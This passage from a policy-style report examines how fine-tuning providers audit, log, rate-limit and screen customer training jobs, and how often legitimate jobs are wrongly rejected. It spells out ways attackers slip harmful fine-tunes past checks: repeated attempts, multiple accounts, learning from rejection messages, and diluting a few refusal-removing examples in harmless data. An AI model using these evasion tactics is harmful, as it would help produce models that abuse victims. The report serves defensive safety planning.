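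Later studies have mostly tried other methods instead of repeating the experiment. Shenoy and colleagues built an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. On nine models trained on encoded data, it produced a correct description in 57.8% of attempts, although the add-on itself had not been trained on encoded text. This is close to the auditing agent's 56.2%, but an attempt counted as correct if any of five guesses was right. All nine models were harmful, so the test did not measure false alarms.

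*CANARY* (2026) looks inside the model for signs of harmful training. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. Its developers claim that it finds contamination at rates far below what classifiers that read only the model's answers can detect. Their data was all artificial medical advice, so the claim needs testing on other subjects before a provider could rely on it.

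*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) provides the best comparison for false positives. It describes a method for finding models that someone has biased on particular tasks. The researchers applied it to 48 clean models, each fine-tuned with examples of a different task. In three runs, the method flagged one, two and one of the 48, or about 2% to 4%. Three of the four errors concerned the same model, which had learned to use the word "record" in nearly every answer. The method could not distinguish this harmless habit from bias without information about what the model had been trained to do.

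A fine-tuning provider does know that, because it has the file, and could use that knowledge to dismiss such an alarm. The 48 models all came from Llama 3.1 8B and shared most of their training data, but they covered far more tasks than the five benign models in the auditing agent study. The results also confirm that repeated audits can produce the same false alarm each time, so running more of them will not always remove it.

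### Cost and delay

An audit with access to the data and questions took about 24 turns and several minutes, and cost about $1. The fine-tuning jobs that Egler and colleagues audited cost $120 on average, so the audit added less than 1% to the cost of a job. Adding benchmarks and summaries makes the audit slower and more expensive. The version with ten separate audits would cost at least $10, or roughly 8% of the cost of an average job, not counting the final agent.

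Audits are harder to pay for on small jobs. Stanford HAI (2024) put the cost of the ten-example job that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals at less than $0.20, so a $1 audit would cost the provider more than five times what it collected for the training. The provider could charge a minimum fee or require more examples, but it could not safely skip the audit for small jobs.

It would also be risky to run a standard benchmark on every model and audit only those that score badly. The benchmark misses models that misbehave only under special conditions, which are the ones that most need an audit. A better way to reduce the work would be to audit every model once and repeat the audit only when the score is borderline.

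The delay seems tolerable for most customers. An example record in OpenAI's guide shows a very small job finishing in about 15 minutes. An audit of several minutes would noticeably lengthen that job but hardly matter to one that runs overnight. The delay would matter more to a company that retrains its model many times a day or has to wait for a person to review a high score.

Intermediate copies of the model add to the testing work, because a copy saved at an earlier epoch may behave differently from the final model. A provider that offers such copies has to test each one or withhold those it has not tested.

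## Logging jobs and model use

A fine-tuned model can pass every test before release and still turn out to be harmful. If a provider discovers this weeks later, it needs records to work out who trained the model, what data they used and whether anyone else has done the same.

### What to record

| Record | How an investigator can use it |
|---|---|
| Account | Find the customer's other jobs, and compare its details with those of other accounts |
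| Dataset fingerprint | Recognise the same data in another job |
| Training settings | Retrain roughly the same model from the file if the customer has deleted the model |
| Grader, in reinforcement fine-tuning | See what behaviour the customer rewarded |
| Check results, with the version of each check | Find jobs that passed a check with a known weakness |
| Name of the resulting model and its saved copies | Connect a request with the job behind it |
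| Later requests and answers | See what people used the model for |

A fingerprint is a short string that a hash function calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and two different files almost never share one. Nobody can rebuild the file from its fingerprint. Changing a single comma changes the whole fingerprint, so a provider should also fingerprint each example separately.

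The sample job record in OpenAI's fine-tuning guide includes the name of the finished model and the seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. The base model can itself be the product of an earlier job, so an investigator may have to trace a model back through several datasets. For reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer submits the grader as part of the job request, so OpenAI can store it with the job. OpenAI also attaches the results of its safety tests to the job, broken down by category. The sample record has no fingerprint of the training file's contents, though the company may keep one internally.

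It is easy to forget to log the version of each check. When the same dataset passes and later fails, as in the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an investigator who doesn't know which version produced each result could easily blame the customer.

### Following the records in one case

Suppose that on March 12 a provider's monitoring flags 80 requests for messages threatening to publish someone's private photos. All 80 went to the same fine-tuned model. An investigator looks up the model's name and finds that account A trained it on January 20 with a file of 500 examples. Both the file and the model had passed the provider's checks.

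The investigator then searches other jobs for the fingerprints of those 500 examples. Two days before A's job, account B had uploaded a file of 500 examples, 460 of which were the same. B's file failed the data check, and the provider closed the account. If A and B stand for the two sets of fingerprints, their similarity is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{460}{540} \approx 0.85$$

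Two strangers can download the same public dataset, so this doesn't prove that one person controlled both accounts. The investigator finds that 300 of the shared examples come from a public dataset. Without them, each file has 200 examples and the two share 160, which gives a similarity of 160/240, or about 0.67. Two unrelated customers are very unlikely to have written 160 identical examples, although one could have bought the file from the other. A shared payment card would strengthen the case that one person controlled both accounts.

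The search also finds account C, which trained a model on exactly the same file as A in February but has hardly used it. The provider can suspend that model before anyone misuses it. Monitoring alone would not have identified C, because its few requests looked normal.

Fingerprints would have missed these links if the customer had reworded every example. Embeddings would match reworded examples more reliably, but they reveal more about the text.

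### Misuse that shows only across many requests

A provider could have caught the 80 threats by checking each request separately, but other misuse is harder to recognise that way. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions people who coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research.

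Stored requests can also help expose a stolen API key, because a thief probably uses the account differently from its owner. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some recent attempts at misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. Anthropic was explaining to customers why it needed their data, and it does not say how many such cases it found or would have missed without stored requests.

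The provider can also compare the requests sent to a fine-tuned model with its training file. If the heating firm's assistant, trained on 400 chats about thermostats, starts receiving questions about explosives, either one of the firm's users is misusing it or someone else has the firm's API key.

### Rechecking old jobs

When researchers publish a new way to evade checks, a provider may want to know whether customers have already used it. A provider with an auditing agent like Egler and colleagues' could run the agent on old jobs as well as new ones.

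Suppose a provider has 50,000 old jobs, 100 of them harmful. With its measured detection rate of 56.2% and false positive rate of 1%, the agent would flag about 56 harmful jobs and 499 legitimate ones. Auditing every job would cost at least $50,000, at $1 or more per audit, and the provider would also need time to review the 555 flagged jobs. It could start with jobs whose models still receive requests. There may be many of these, since OpenAI, for example, keeps fine-tuned models available until it retires their base models.

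OpenAI screens a reinforcement fine-tuning file when a customer first starts a job with it, and a file that passes can be reused without delay. This is convenient for customers trying out different settings. But unless the provider cancels old approvals when it improves its screening, a file that passed the old screening can still be used in new jobs.

The provider needs the training file or the model, preferably both, to recheck a job properly. A fingerprint is enough only when the provider already has a copy of the harmful file to compare it with.

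### Warnings, blocks and safety identifiers

According to its developer guide, OpenAI classifies requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

The warning gives an honest customer time to find out which of its users is causing the trouble. Dishonest customers also get the warning, and perhaps the same week to respond, although OpenAI says it may also limit or block an account for suspicious activity.

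A safety identifier is a code that the customer sends with each request to show which end user it came from. If one of the thousands of people using a customer's product asks about nerve agents, the provider can block only that person instead of cutting off the entire organisation. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests hashing the user's username or email address to make the code, so that OpenAI can recognise a returning user without learning who they are. For visitors who haven't logged in, the customer can send a code for the session instead.

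OpenAI may first delay its answer to a suspicious user while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident that the user has broken its rules, it blocks the user's identifier. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock identifiers, so one blocked by mistake could stay blocked permanently. The only grounds it currently gives for restricting identifiers are risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, although it says the criteria may change. Someone who uses a model to write blackmail messages may therefore never trigger such a block.

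OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but does not require them, and it relies on customers to assign them honestly. The identifiers work well for finding an abusive user of an honest customer's product, but they do little when the customer has trained a harmful model for its own use, because it can make up the users too. Microsoft's similar method for finding abusive end users also depends on the user information that customers send.

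### Whether fine-tuned models are covered

OpenAI's published process for GPT-5 probably does not cover customers' fine-tuned models. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning listed only GPT-4.1 models, and its reinforcement fine-tuning works only on o4-mini, all of which are older than GPT-5. OpenAI says it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, but it evidently means the tests before release.

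OpenAI still monitors fine-tuned models in other ways. Customers use them through the same API channels as its other models, and OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for all API use by default. Those channels also accept safety identifiers, but it is unclear how much access a block removes. OpenAI says that a blocked identifier loses access to all its models, but describes the resulting error as applying to GPT-5 requests, so a blocked person might still be able to use a fine-tuned GPT-4.1.

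Microsoft says in its documentation that its content filters check requests and answers for both base and fine-tuned models, and it describes abuse monitoring for the whole family of models it hosts on the same service.

### How long providers keep data

A training file may contain patient notes, unpublished source code or complaints with customers' names attached. If the provider keeps a copy, a thief or a careless employee could expose it. Anthropic reports that businesses also have to update their contracts and tell their own customers whenever a new company stores their data.

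Microsoft keeps only the final verdict from its safety evaluations, which protects customers but limits later investigation. If Microsoft found that its limit for violent answers had been too lax, it could not use these records to identify the models that had barely passed. The uploaded file may still exist, because Microsoft stores it in the customer's own part of the service, but the customer can delete it at any time.

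| Provider | Requests and answers | Fine-tuning data | Reduced retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs by default | Files and job records kept until deleted | Approved customers can keep their content out of the logs, but fine-tuning files and jobs are not eligible for zero retention |
| Microsoft | May store a sample for human review if it detects signs of abuse | Files and models kept until the customer deletes them; only the verdict from evaluations | Approved customers can turn off this storage and human review; automated review may continue |
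| Anthropic | 30 days for its most capable models, under a policy in force since June 9, 2026 | Not covered by this policy | Zero retention on other models for organisations that have arranged it; storage under the customer's control is on its way |

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule mainly affected organisations that had previously arranged for it to keep none of their data. In September 2026, Anthropic partly relaxed the rule, announcing that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, was ready.

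Under OpenAI's 30-day limit, the logs of January's requests in the blackmail case would normally be gone by March 12. If account A had also deleted its training file and job record, the investigator might know which model wrote the threats but be unable to find out what data it was fine-tuned on. OpenAI can keep logs for longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to prevent harm, but it would have to recognize the need before the data was deleted.

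Under zero retention, OpenAI can exclude requests to a customer's fine-tuned model from its logs, but it still stores the training file and job record until the customer deletes them. It may therefore have the whole dataset but no record of what anyone asked the model. Exceptions to zero retention include images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI always keeps for manual review.

### Four compromises and what they give up

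Keeping fingerprints instead of text lets a provider find repeated datasets without storing anybody's support chats, but the provider can't read the data again or run a better classifier on it later. Under zero retention, Anthropic can temporarily keep hashed prompts for a different purpose, which is to improve performance by recognising prompts it has already processed. Fingerprints can still reveal text that is short and predictable. Anyone who knows the hash function and the wording of a form can work out a date of birth by calculating the fingerprint for every possible date and finding the one that matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents outsiders from doing this, but not the provider.

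Encryption can protect the full text, and how much access the provider gives up depends on who holds the key. Microsoft encrypts stored files and fine-tuned models by default. For fine-tuned models from its wider catalogue, customers can add a second layer of encryption with their own key, according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*. Encrypting stored data mainly protects it against theft and does not determine what automated monitoring may examine while the model is running.

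OpenAI and Anthropic have designed systems that look for patterns across many requests while the customer controls the stored text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing its version, Private Safety Processing, with early customers. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives an alert with the type of activity and its severity but cannot read the conversation behind it, which makes false alarms harder to recognise. OpenAI can still act against the customer, who may choose to share the text in an appeal.

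Anthropic's system sends alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate them. This suits a bank worried about stolen credentials, because the bank wants to stop the thief as much as Anthropic does, but it is a poor arrangement if the customer is misusing the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer also has to staff the alert queue. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud company for storage.

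These designs do not yet solve the problem for training data. OpenAI now lists Private Safety Processing among its data controls, but fine-tuning files and jobs are not eligible for the version in which OpenAI stores encrypted content. Anthropic's announcement covers the use of its own models and does not mention fine-tuning.

Short retention is simpler and limits how much data a thief could steal at once. But a provider that keeps all its logs for only 30 days and learns in December about a technique customers have used since January can recheck only about a twelfth of the year's jobs. Anthropic keeps conversations longer if its automated systems have flagged them. This helps with known kinds of misuse, but the systems don't flag data from a new technique that evades their checks, so the provider deletes data it will later want to examine.

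Restricting human review lets a provider keep data while making it hard for employees to browse. Anthropic allows only a small group of approved reviewers to read retained conversations, and records each access in a log the reviewers cannot alter. Microsoft's reviewers use secure workstations, need a manager's approval and retrieve data by the ID of a particular request. They can see only material that the monitoring system has flagged or that belongs to a possible pattern of abuse. An investigator under such rules would struggle to find account C, whose few requests looked normal. Microsoft warns that its abuse detection may be less accurate if human review is turned off.

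A fine-tuning provider could combine these measures by keeping job records and fingerprints for years but deleting ordinary requests after 30 days. It could also keep each training file, encrypted, for as long as the model is in use, and retire the model if the customer deletes the file. The provider could then recheck every active model. However, a hospital that had to erase one patient's records might have to retrain its model, even though it had done nothing wrong. Testing the model without the file would avoid this problem, but Egler and colleagues' agent caught almost nothing when it could only query the models.

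## Limiting how often a customer can train

Providers already limit fine-tuning in several ways, mainly to share out computing power. Most of these limits are far too loose to stop a customer from changing the data and trying again after a harmful job fails a check.

### The limits in force

A cap on jobs per day limits how many times a customer can train. A cap on simultaneous jobs is looser, because a customer whose jobs take 20 minutes can still run 72 a day one after another. Caps on dataset size limit how much data goes into one job, and caps on requests limit how much the customer can use the finished model.

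Microsoft applies most of its fine-tuning limits to a "resource", one instance of the service that the customer sets up. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas* lists the limits on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, each project can run at least one tuning job at a time, counted across all regions and models. OpenAI's *Rate limits* omits the fine-tuning limits, which customers have to look up in their accounts. In *Limit of fine tuned models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported caps of 48 jobs a day for customers on higher payment tiers and 20 a day for GPT-4o mini.

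| Limit | Values | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per day | OpenAI: 48 or 20, according to users | Capacity |
| Simultaneous jobs | Microsoft: 3 per resource, or 5 on a cheaper tier that uses idle machines, with up to 20 more waiting; Google Cloud: at least 1 per project; AWS: 10 scheduled | Capacity |
| Dataset size | Microsoft: 512 MB per file; Google Cloud: 1 GB per file; AWS: 10,000 or 20,000 examples for most text models | Capacity |
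| Requests to the finished model | AWS: 200 to 2,000 a minute, depending on the model | Capacity |
| Monthly spending | OpenAI: $100 to $200,000, depending on past payments | Billing |

The providers rarely explain individual limits, so the last column is partly inferred from how the limits work. OpenAI includes abuse among its reasons for rate limits in general, but its example is someone flooding the API with requests to overload it. Microsoft has raised its limit from one job at a time per resource to three, as one would expect if it had gained computing power. AWS's *Quotas* lists a default of one multi-turn reinforcement fine-tuning job at a time on SageMaker, another Amazon service, and customers can ask for more. None of the four companies presents its fine-tuning limits as a defence against harmful training.

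### Why a cap on volume does little

Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with one fine-tuning job of ten examples, which would fit under every limit in the table. Microsoft tells customers that ten examples, its minimum, will not noticeably influence a model's responses. That may be true of teaching a model a new skill, but it was not true here. A higher minimum would not help much, because a customer can put ten harmful examples in a file with 990 harmless ones.

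Caps on requests are also high. AWS allows 200 requests a minute, or 288,000 a day, to a fine-tuned version of Amazon's Nova Pro, while someone using it to write threats to a former partner needs only a handful. The daily cap of 1.152 billion tokens adds no further limit, because it equals 24 hours of use at the per-minute cap of 800,000 tokens.

A provider could set a much lower request limit for the first few days after training. This would restrict large-scale fraud while the provider gathered evidence from monitoring, but it would hurt a business that launches its model to many users at once. In *Rate limit discrepancies across fine-tuned models*, a customer with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini reported hitting a limit of 250,000 tokens a minute almost immediately.

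### How repeated attempts add up

Let d be a check's detection rate, and suppose that its verdicts on different attempts are independent. The chance that it catches all n attempts is dⁿ, so the chance that at least one passes is

$$P(\text{at least one passes}) = 1 - d^n$$

The best detection rate that Egler and colleagues measured for their auditing agent at 1% false positives was d = 0.562. At that rate, a malicious customer has a 43.8% chance of success with one attempt, 82.2% with three and 94.4% with five. At 48 jobs a day, success within a day is practically certain. Even with a cap of one job a day, the customer has a 94.4% chance of succeeding within five days.

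A low cap is more useful when a person reviews flagged jobs. If a review takes a day and the customer can submit only one job a day, the reviewer can reach a decision before the customer has made many attempts. If the customer can submit 48 jobs a day, they may have a harmful model before anyone has looked at the first flagged job.

If the provider suspends the account after the first detection, repeated attempts don't raise the customer's chance of getting at least one harmful model past the check, which stays at 43.8%. The customer gets a second attempt only if the first one passed, and by then they already have a harmful model. On average they would get (1 − d)/d, or about 0.8, harmful models past the check before losing the account, compared with 2.2 from five attempts without suspension.

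The suspension has to cover jobs that are already running. If a customer submits three at once and the provider blocks only those it catches, the chance that at least one passes is again 82.2%.

Suspension is also hard on honest customers who train a lot. If the check wrongly flags 1% of harmless jobs, a team that runs 30 jobs a day will be flagged about once every three days on average. The provider can wait for a second or third detection before suspending an account. If it waits for m detections, and the check catches each malicious attempt with probability d, a malicious customer fails only when the check catches all of their first m attempts, so their chance of success is 1 − dᵐ.

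| Detections before suspension | Chance that a malicious customer gets a harmful model | Chance that the harmless team loses its account within a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| 2 | 68.4% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 82.2% | 0.3% |

A better option than any in the table is to pause the account after the first detection until a reviewer has looked at the job. If the reviewer judges correctly, the malicious customer's chance stays at 43.8%, and the harmless team loses a few hours instead of its account.

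A customer can get around suspension by opening several accounts. If each account is suspended after one detection, a customer with k accounts has a 1 − dᵏ chance of success, so five accounts bring it back to 94.4%. Suspension therefore depends on identity checks that stop one person from opening many accounts. The provider also has to apply the suspension at the right level. Microsoft lets a customer set up 30 resources per region under one subscription, so blocking one resource would leave up to 29 others in that region. It also does not enforce its quotas across a whole organisation, which may hold several subscriptions.

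A second account is weak evidence of bad intent, because honest customers open them too. In *Fine-Tuning Queue/Jobs Taking Several Hours to Start With Gemini/Vertex AI*, a Google Cloud customer whose jobs were stuck in a queue wrote that they had opened a new account, which didn't help.

### Real attempts are not independent

Resubmitting the same data usually helps less than the formula predicts. Suppose a check catches half of all attack types every time and the other half only 12.4% of the time. The average detection rate is still 56.2%, but a customer who picks a type at random and tries it five times has about a 50% chance of success, rather than the 94.4% the formula gives, because repeating a type that the check always catches never works.

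An auditing agent can give the same job different scores on different days, so a rejected file might pass if the customer resubmits it unchanged. The provider can prevent this by recognising the file from its fingerprint and applying the earlier verdict.

A customer who learns from each rejection is more likely to get past the checks than the formula predicts. If the detection rate falls from 56.2% on the first attempt to 40% on the second and 20% on the third, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 1 − 0.562 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 95.5%. The 40% and 20% are hypothetical, because nobody has published a measurement of how quickly attackers improve against these checks.

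### What a rejection reveals

A customer learns from any rejection that the last file or model was unacceptable. Microsoft also names the failed categories and says whether the data or the finished model failed, so a customer whose model fails knows that the training file passed. If the message includes a count, like the one Ayala posted, the customer can also see whether an edit brought the file closer to passing.

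Honest customers need much of this information, and without it they might give up or delete good examples at random. But the same message saves malicious customers time, and a provider cannot easily write one that helps only honest customers.

One compromise is to give full details after the first rejection and fewer after each later one. By the third, the customer might have to explain the project to a support employee before learning more. Most careless uploads probably need only one or two corrections, but the policy would frustrate a customer whose harmless file keeps failing.

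Microsoft's policy of not charging for failed jobs raises a similar problem. At a detection rate of 56.2%, again assuming independence, a malicious customer needs an average of 1/(1 − d), or about 2.3, attempts to get one model through. Jobs in Egler and colleagues' study cost $120 on average, so success would cost about $274 if the provider charged for every attempt, but only $120 if failures are free.

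Charging for rejected jobs would be unfair to customers whose jobs the provider rejected by mistake. A provider could make the first few rejections free, charge for later ones, and refund the customer if a reviewer finds the job harmless. The charge would then fall mostly on people whose jobs keep getting rejected, but it would do little by itself to deter someone whose ten-example job costs 20 cents.

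### Delays, rejection caps and earned limits

A provider can announce its verdicts the next day instead of within minutes. The chance of success after n attempts stays the same, but the attempts take longer. With a day's delay, a customer limited to one job at a time needs five days for five attempts, while a customer running three jobs at once gets three verdicts a day. The provider has to delay approvals as well. If approvals arrived within an hour and rejections the next day, a customer who had heard nothing after two hours would know the job had been rejected. Delays therefore slow down every customer, including the great majority whose jobs pass.

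A cap on rejected jobs is better targeted. A team could run as many jobs as it liked, as long as no more than two a week were rejected. A malicious customer's chance of success in a given week would be the same as with suspension after two detections, but the customer could try again the following week. Similarly, OpenAI counts unsuccessful ordinary requests towards its per-minute limit, so constantly resending a request does not work.

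The cap should count safety evaluation results rather than jobs, because one job may produce more than one result. Microsoft, for example, lets customers pause a job partway through and deploy the partly trained model once it has passed the safety evaluation.

Limits that rise with a good record restrict new accounts most. Existing schemes base limits mainly on spending. OpenAI puts a customer who has paid $5 on its lowest paid tier and one who has paid $1,000 on its highest. Microsoft has seven tiers for ordinary use of its models and moves customers up based on usage, payment history and whether they have an enterprise agreement. Payment history may expose stolen cards, but a criminal with $1,000 can reach OpenAI's top tier without revealing anything about what they train.

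A record of passed safety checks would be more informative. If the checks detect 56.2% of harmful jobs and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, a customer who submits only harmful jobs has a 1.6% chance of passing five checks in a row, while an honest customer has a 95% chance. Such a record is strong evidence that a customer isn't submitting only harmful jobs, but it is no evidence against an attacker who submits five harmless jobs first. It also makes an established customer's account more valuable to a thief. A provider should therefore allow customers with good records to run more jobs, but should check those jobs as strictly as any others.

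These measures work best together. For example, a provider could limit new accounts to a few training jobs a day, raise the limit as their jobs pass screening, and send an account to a reviewer after a job is rejected. OpenAI recommends a simpler approach to developers who build products on its models. They would set a usage limit for each user and apply a hard cap or manual review to anyone who exceeds it.

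### A team that runs 30 experiments a day

Suppose a software company wants to compare five versions of its dataset, three learning rates (how strongly each update changes the weights) and two epoch counts (how many times training goes through the dataset). That makes 30 jobs. If each takes an hour, the company finishes in ten hours running three at once, but needs 30 hours under Google Cloud's default of one at a time. Under the reported cap of 20 jobs a day for GPT-4o mini, it has to continue the next day. If it repeats the exercise daily, it will reach Microsoft's limit of 100 training jobs per resource on the fourth day.

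A cap of one job a day would still give a persistent attacker good odds within a week, and it would stretch the same comparison over a month. Delays do the most harm when each experiment depends on the last. Under this cap, a team that normally fits five rounds into a day would need most of a week.

Some businesses also train a separate model for each client. In *Finetuning rate-limit lift?*, a customer on OpenAI's highest tier asked to run more than three roughly hour-long jobs at once, because clients sometimes signed up in bursts. Another forum user needed models for at least 500 clients. Training 500 models would take 11 days at 48 jobs a day, or 25 days at 20 a day.

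The provider could reduce the burden by capping new datasets instead of jobs. The software company's 30 jobs use only five datasets, so a cap of ten new datasets a day would not restrict its experiments. The provider would still have to test all 30 models and count every failure, since the training settings affect how well a model's refusals survive. The cap would not help the business with 500 clients, which would need an exception because each client brings a new dataset. Customers can already ask Google Cloud for more simultaneous jobs, but AWS lists its cap of ten scheduled jobs as not adjustable.

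## Legitimate jobs that are wrongly blocked

A rate limit usually delays an honest customer's work, but wrongly blocking a job can end the customer's project. When harmful jobs are rare, most of the customers a check blocks are honest, even if the check seldom makes a mistake.

### One correct flag in 19

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, 10 of them harmful, and runs an auditing agent on every one. Egler and colleagues measured a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. At those rates, the agent would flag about 6 harmful jobs and 100 legitimate ones, so only about one in 19 flagged jobs would be harmful.

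If π is the share of jobs that are harmful, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, the precision, or share of flags that are right, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

| Harmful jobs in 10,000 (assumed) | Harmful jobs flagged | Legitimate jobs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 99.9 | 5.3%, or one flag in 19 |
| 100 | 56.2 | 99.0 | 36.2%, or about one flag in three |

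Both shares of harmful jobs are assumptions. OpenAI and Microsoft have not published a real one.

In the first case, reducing false positives would help much more than catching more harmful jobs. If the agent caught all ten harmful jobs, still only one in 11 flags would be correct. If its false positive rate fell to 0.1% instead, over a third would be. With a looser threshold, Egler and colleagues' agent caught 60.1% of harmful jobs at a false positive rate of 5%. It would still catch about six harmful jobs here, but it would flag 500 legitimate ones.

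So many wrong flags can also make a provider miss the harmful jobs its agent did catch, because a reviewer who has just cleared 18 harmless jobs may check the next one less carefully. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes how false alarms overload staff until they start to ignore real ones.

Tests in which half the cases are harmful understate the share of flags that would be wrong if harmful cases were rare. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that checks messages for fraud and bullying. On English messages about social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or passwords), 95.7% of the service's flags were right. About half of those messages were harmful. If only 1% had been, Tuzhykov calculates, as few as 8.3% of the flags could have been right.

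Precision also depends on what the harmless cases look like. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives results for a detector of attacks on AI agents, assuming that 2% of cases are attacks. The detector's alerts were right 11.7% of the time when all the harmless cases were ordinary, but 3.9% of the time when they were all hard cases, which it flagged more often. A fine-tuning provider with many customers in computer security should therefore expect more false alarms than one whose customers mostly sell heating controls.

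A provider can limit false alarms without knowing how common misuse is. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets the threshold using harmless cases alone. A provider whose reviewers can handle 50 false alarms per 10,000 jobs can run the check on jobs it knows to be legitimate and choose a threshold that only 0.5% of them reach. A coarse score makes this harder. If 1% of legitimate jobs score 10 out of 10, every threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 1%.

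### Complaints from customers

On OpenAI's and Microsoft's forums, customers have described many rejected fine-tuning jobs. These individual complaints do not measure the error rate, because customers whose jobs pass have little reason to post, and outsiders usually cannot inspect the submitted files.

Customers' estimates of wrong rejections can be unreliable. In the forum thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, the user wguo6358 wrote that OpenAI had wrongly rejected almost 80% of their images of industrial settings. The user later realised that some of the images accidentally contained human faces, which OpenAI's rules forbid. Another customer in the thread estimated about 100 wrong rejections among 22,000 images, or 0.5%, but pointed out that the same error message covered both rule breaches and failed downloads.

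Other cases are harder to dismiss. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* whose rejected file had passed OpenAI's public classifier reported using a threshold of 0.001, far stricter than normal. The customer who started *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* ran two jobs at once on the same data, except that one labelled the standing instructions "system" and the other "developer". Only one job went through. If the account is accurate, the different results had nothing to do with any harm in the examples.

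Verdicts can also change over time. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a previously accepted dataset failed, OpenAI then updated its system, and a reply advised waiting a day or two before retrying. In *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA*, Lin (2025) asked Microsoft whether the threshold for detecting CAPTCHAs had changed that month. Microsoft runs the service, but its representative was apparently unsure and answered that OpenAI had "likely" made the detection stricter.

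Some jobs fail without a verdict on the customer's data. In *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a customer's job finished training, then failed during the safety test because of an internal error. Another user suggested training the model to refuse more often, but warned that OpenAI's file check may reject examples that contain refusals because the questions in them are harmful. If that's right, a customer could fail the file check by following OpenAI's advice for passing the safety test.

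### Time, data and money

Even if the provider doesn't charge for a rejected job, the customer has still put work into preparing it. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, the forum user thomas11 complained that OpenAI had flagged a $500 job for harassment, and said the data taught a small programming language and contained "ZERO" harassment. OpenAI's automated support replied that it had not charged for the failed job. By then, the customer had spent a week trying to run the job again, and the new attempt was stuck at the file check.

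Removing suspicious examples can ruin a dataset and still not get it approved. One customer in *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files* deleted every example that the public classifier had put in any harmful category. This left 6% of the original data, and OpenAI rejected that too. The customer who started the thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* asked whether OpenAI had a hidden limit on the total risk across all examples. OpenAI did not answer in the thread.

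In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic who wanted to classify political speech gave a different reason for keeping every example, since deleting any would make the new model's results impossible to compare with those of an earlier model trained on the full data. OpenAI's support recommended removing examples anyway. Support later encouraged the researcher to try again, but OpenAI then also rejected a public dataset of political tweets that researchers use as a benchmark.

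Other customers in the thread split their files and submitted the pieces separately to find the offending examples. A malicious customer testing the limits of the check would do much the same. A provider that caps rejected jobs or suspends accounts after repeated failures may therefore punish people who are only trying to comply.

In wguo6358's thread, an OpenAI employee wrote that the company had kept its error messages "intentionally vague at first to prevent abuse". The employee was working on clearer ones and offered to tell wguo6358 which images to look at, but this help depended on an employee happening to read the thread and looking up the job by hand.

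### Who gets stopped most often

The false positive rate can average 1% and still be much higher for some customers. Suppose 500 of the 9,990 legitimate jobs involve violence, malware or other subjects that easily trigger the check. If the check wrongly flags 15% of those jobs and 0.26% of the rest, it flags about 100 legitimate jobs, or 1% overall, and 75 of them involve those subjects. These numbers are invented, but the customers' complaints and the audits of harmless models both suggest that errors are concentrated in such subjects.

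Content moderation teams have the clearest problem, because a model has to be trained on violent posts to recognise them. The job Ayala could not run at Microsoft was for such a classifier, and her organisation had permission to change its content filters. She wrote that the flagged examples were essential to the classifier. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a customer described fine-tuning on moderation examples as "effectively impossible".

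Security firms train models on insecure code and descriptions of attacks. Egler and colleagues' agent sometimes gave high risk scores even to code written for teaching. A stricter check might not distinguish these firms from criminals, because both may use the same code, so the provider needs to know what the finished model is for.

Medical data can also cause false alarms, as the same agent's mistake over the protein dataset showed. A moderation classifier might also wrongly flag a psychiatric clinic's notes on self-harm or a law firm's witness statements from an assault case. These two examples are guesses based on how classifiers work, since none of the customer cases described here involves a clinic or a law firm.

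Weak evidence suggests that speakers of less common languages face more errors. The agent gave high scores to a Kashmiri model that was mostly harmless. Tuzhykov found a false positive rate of 4.3% on messages originally written in Ukrainian, compared with 1.3% in English, but the margins of error overlapped. On messages translated from English into Ukrainian, the rate was only 0.8%. Ukrainian also has far more speakers and online text than Kashmiri, so these rates provide little evidence about rare languages.

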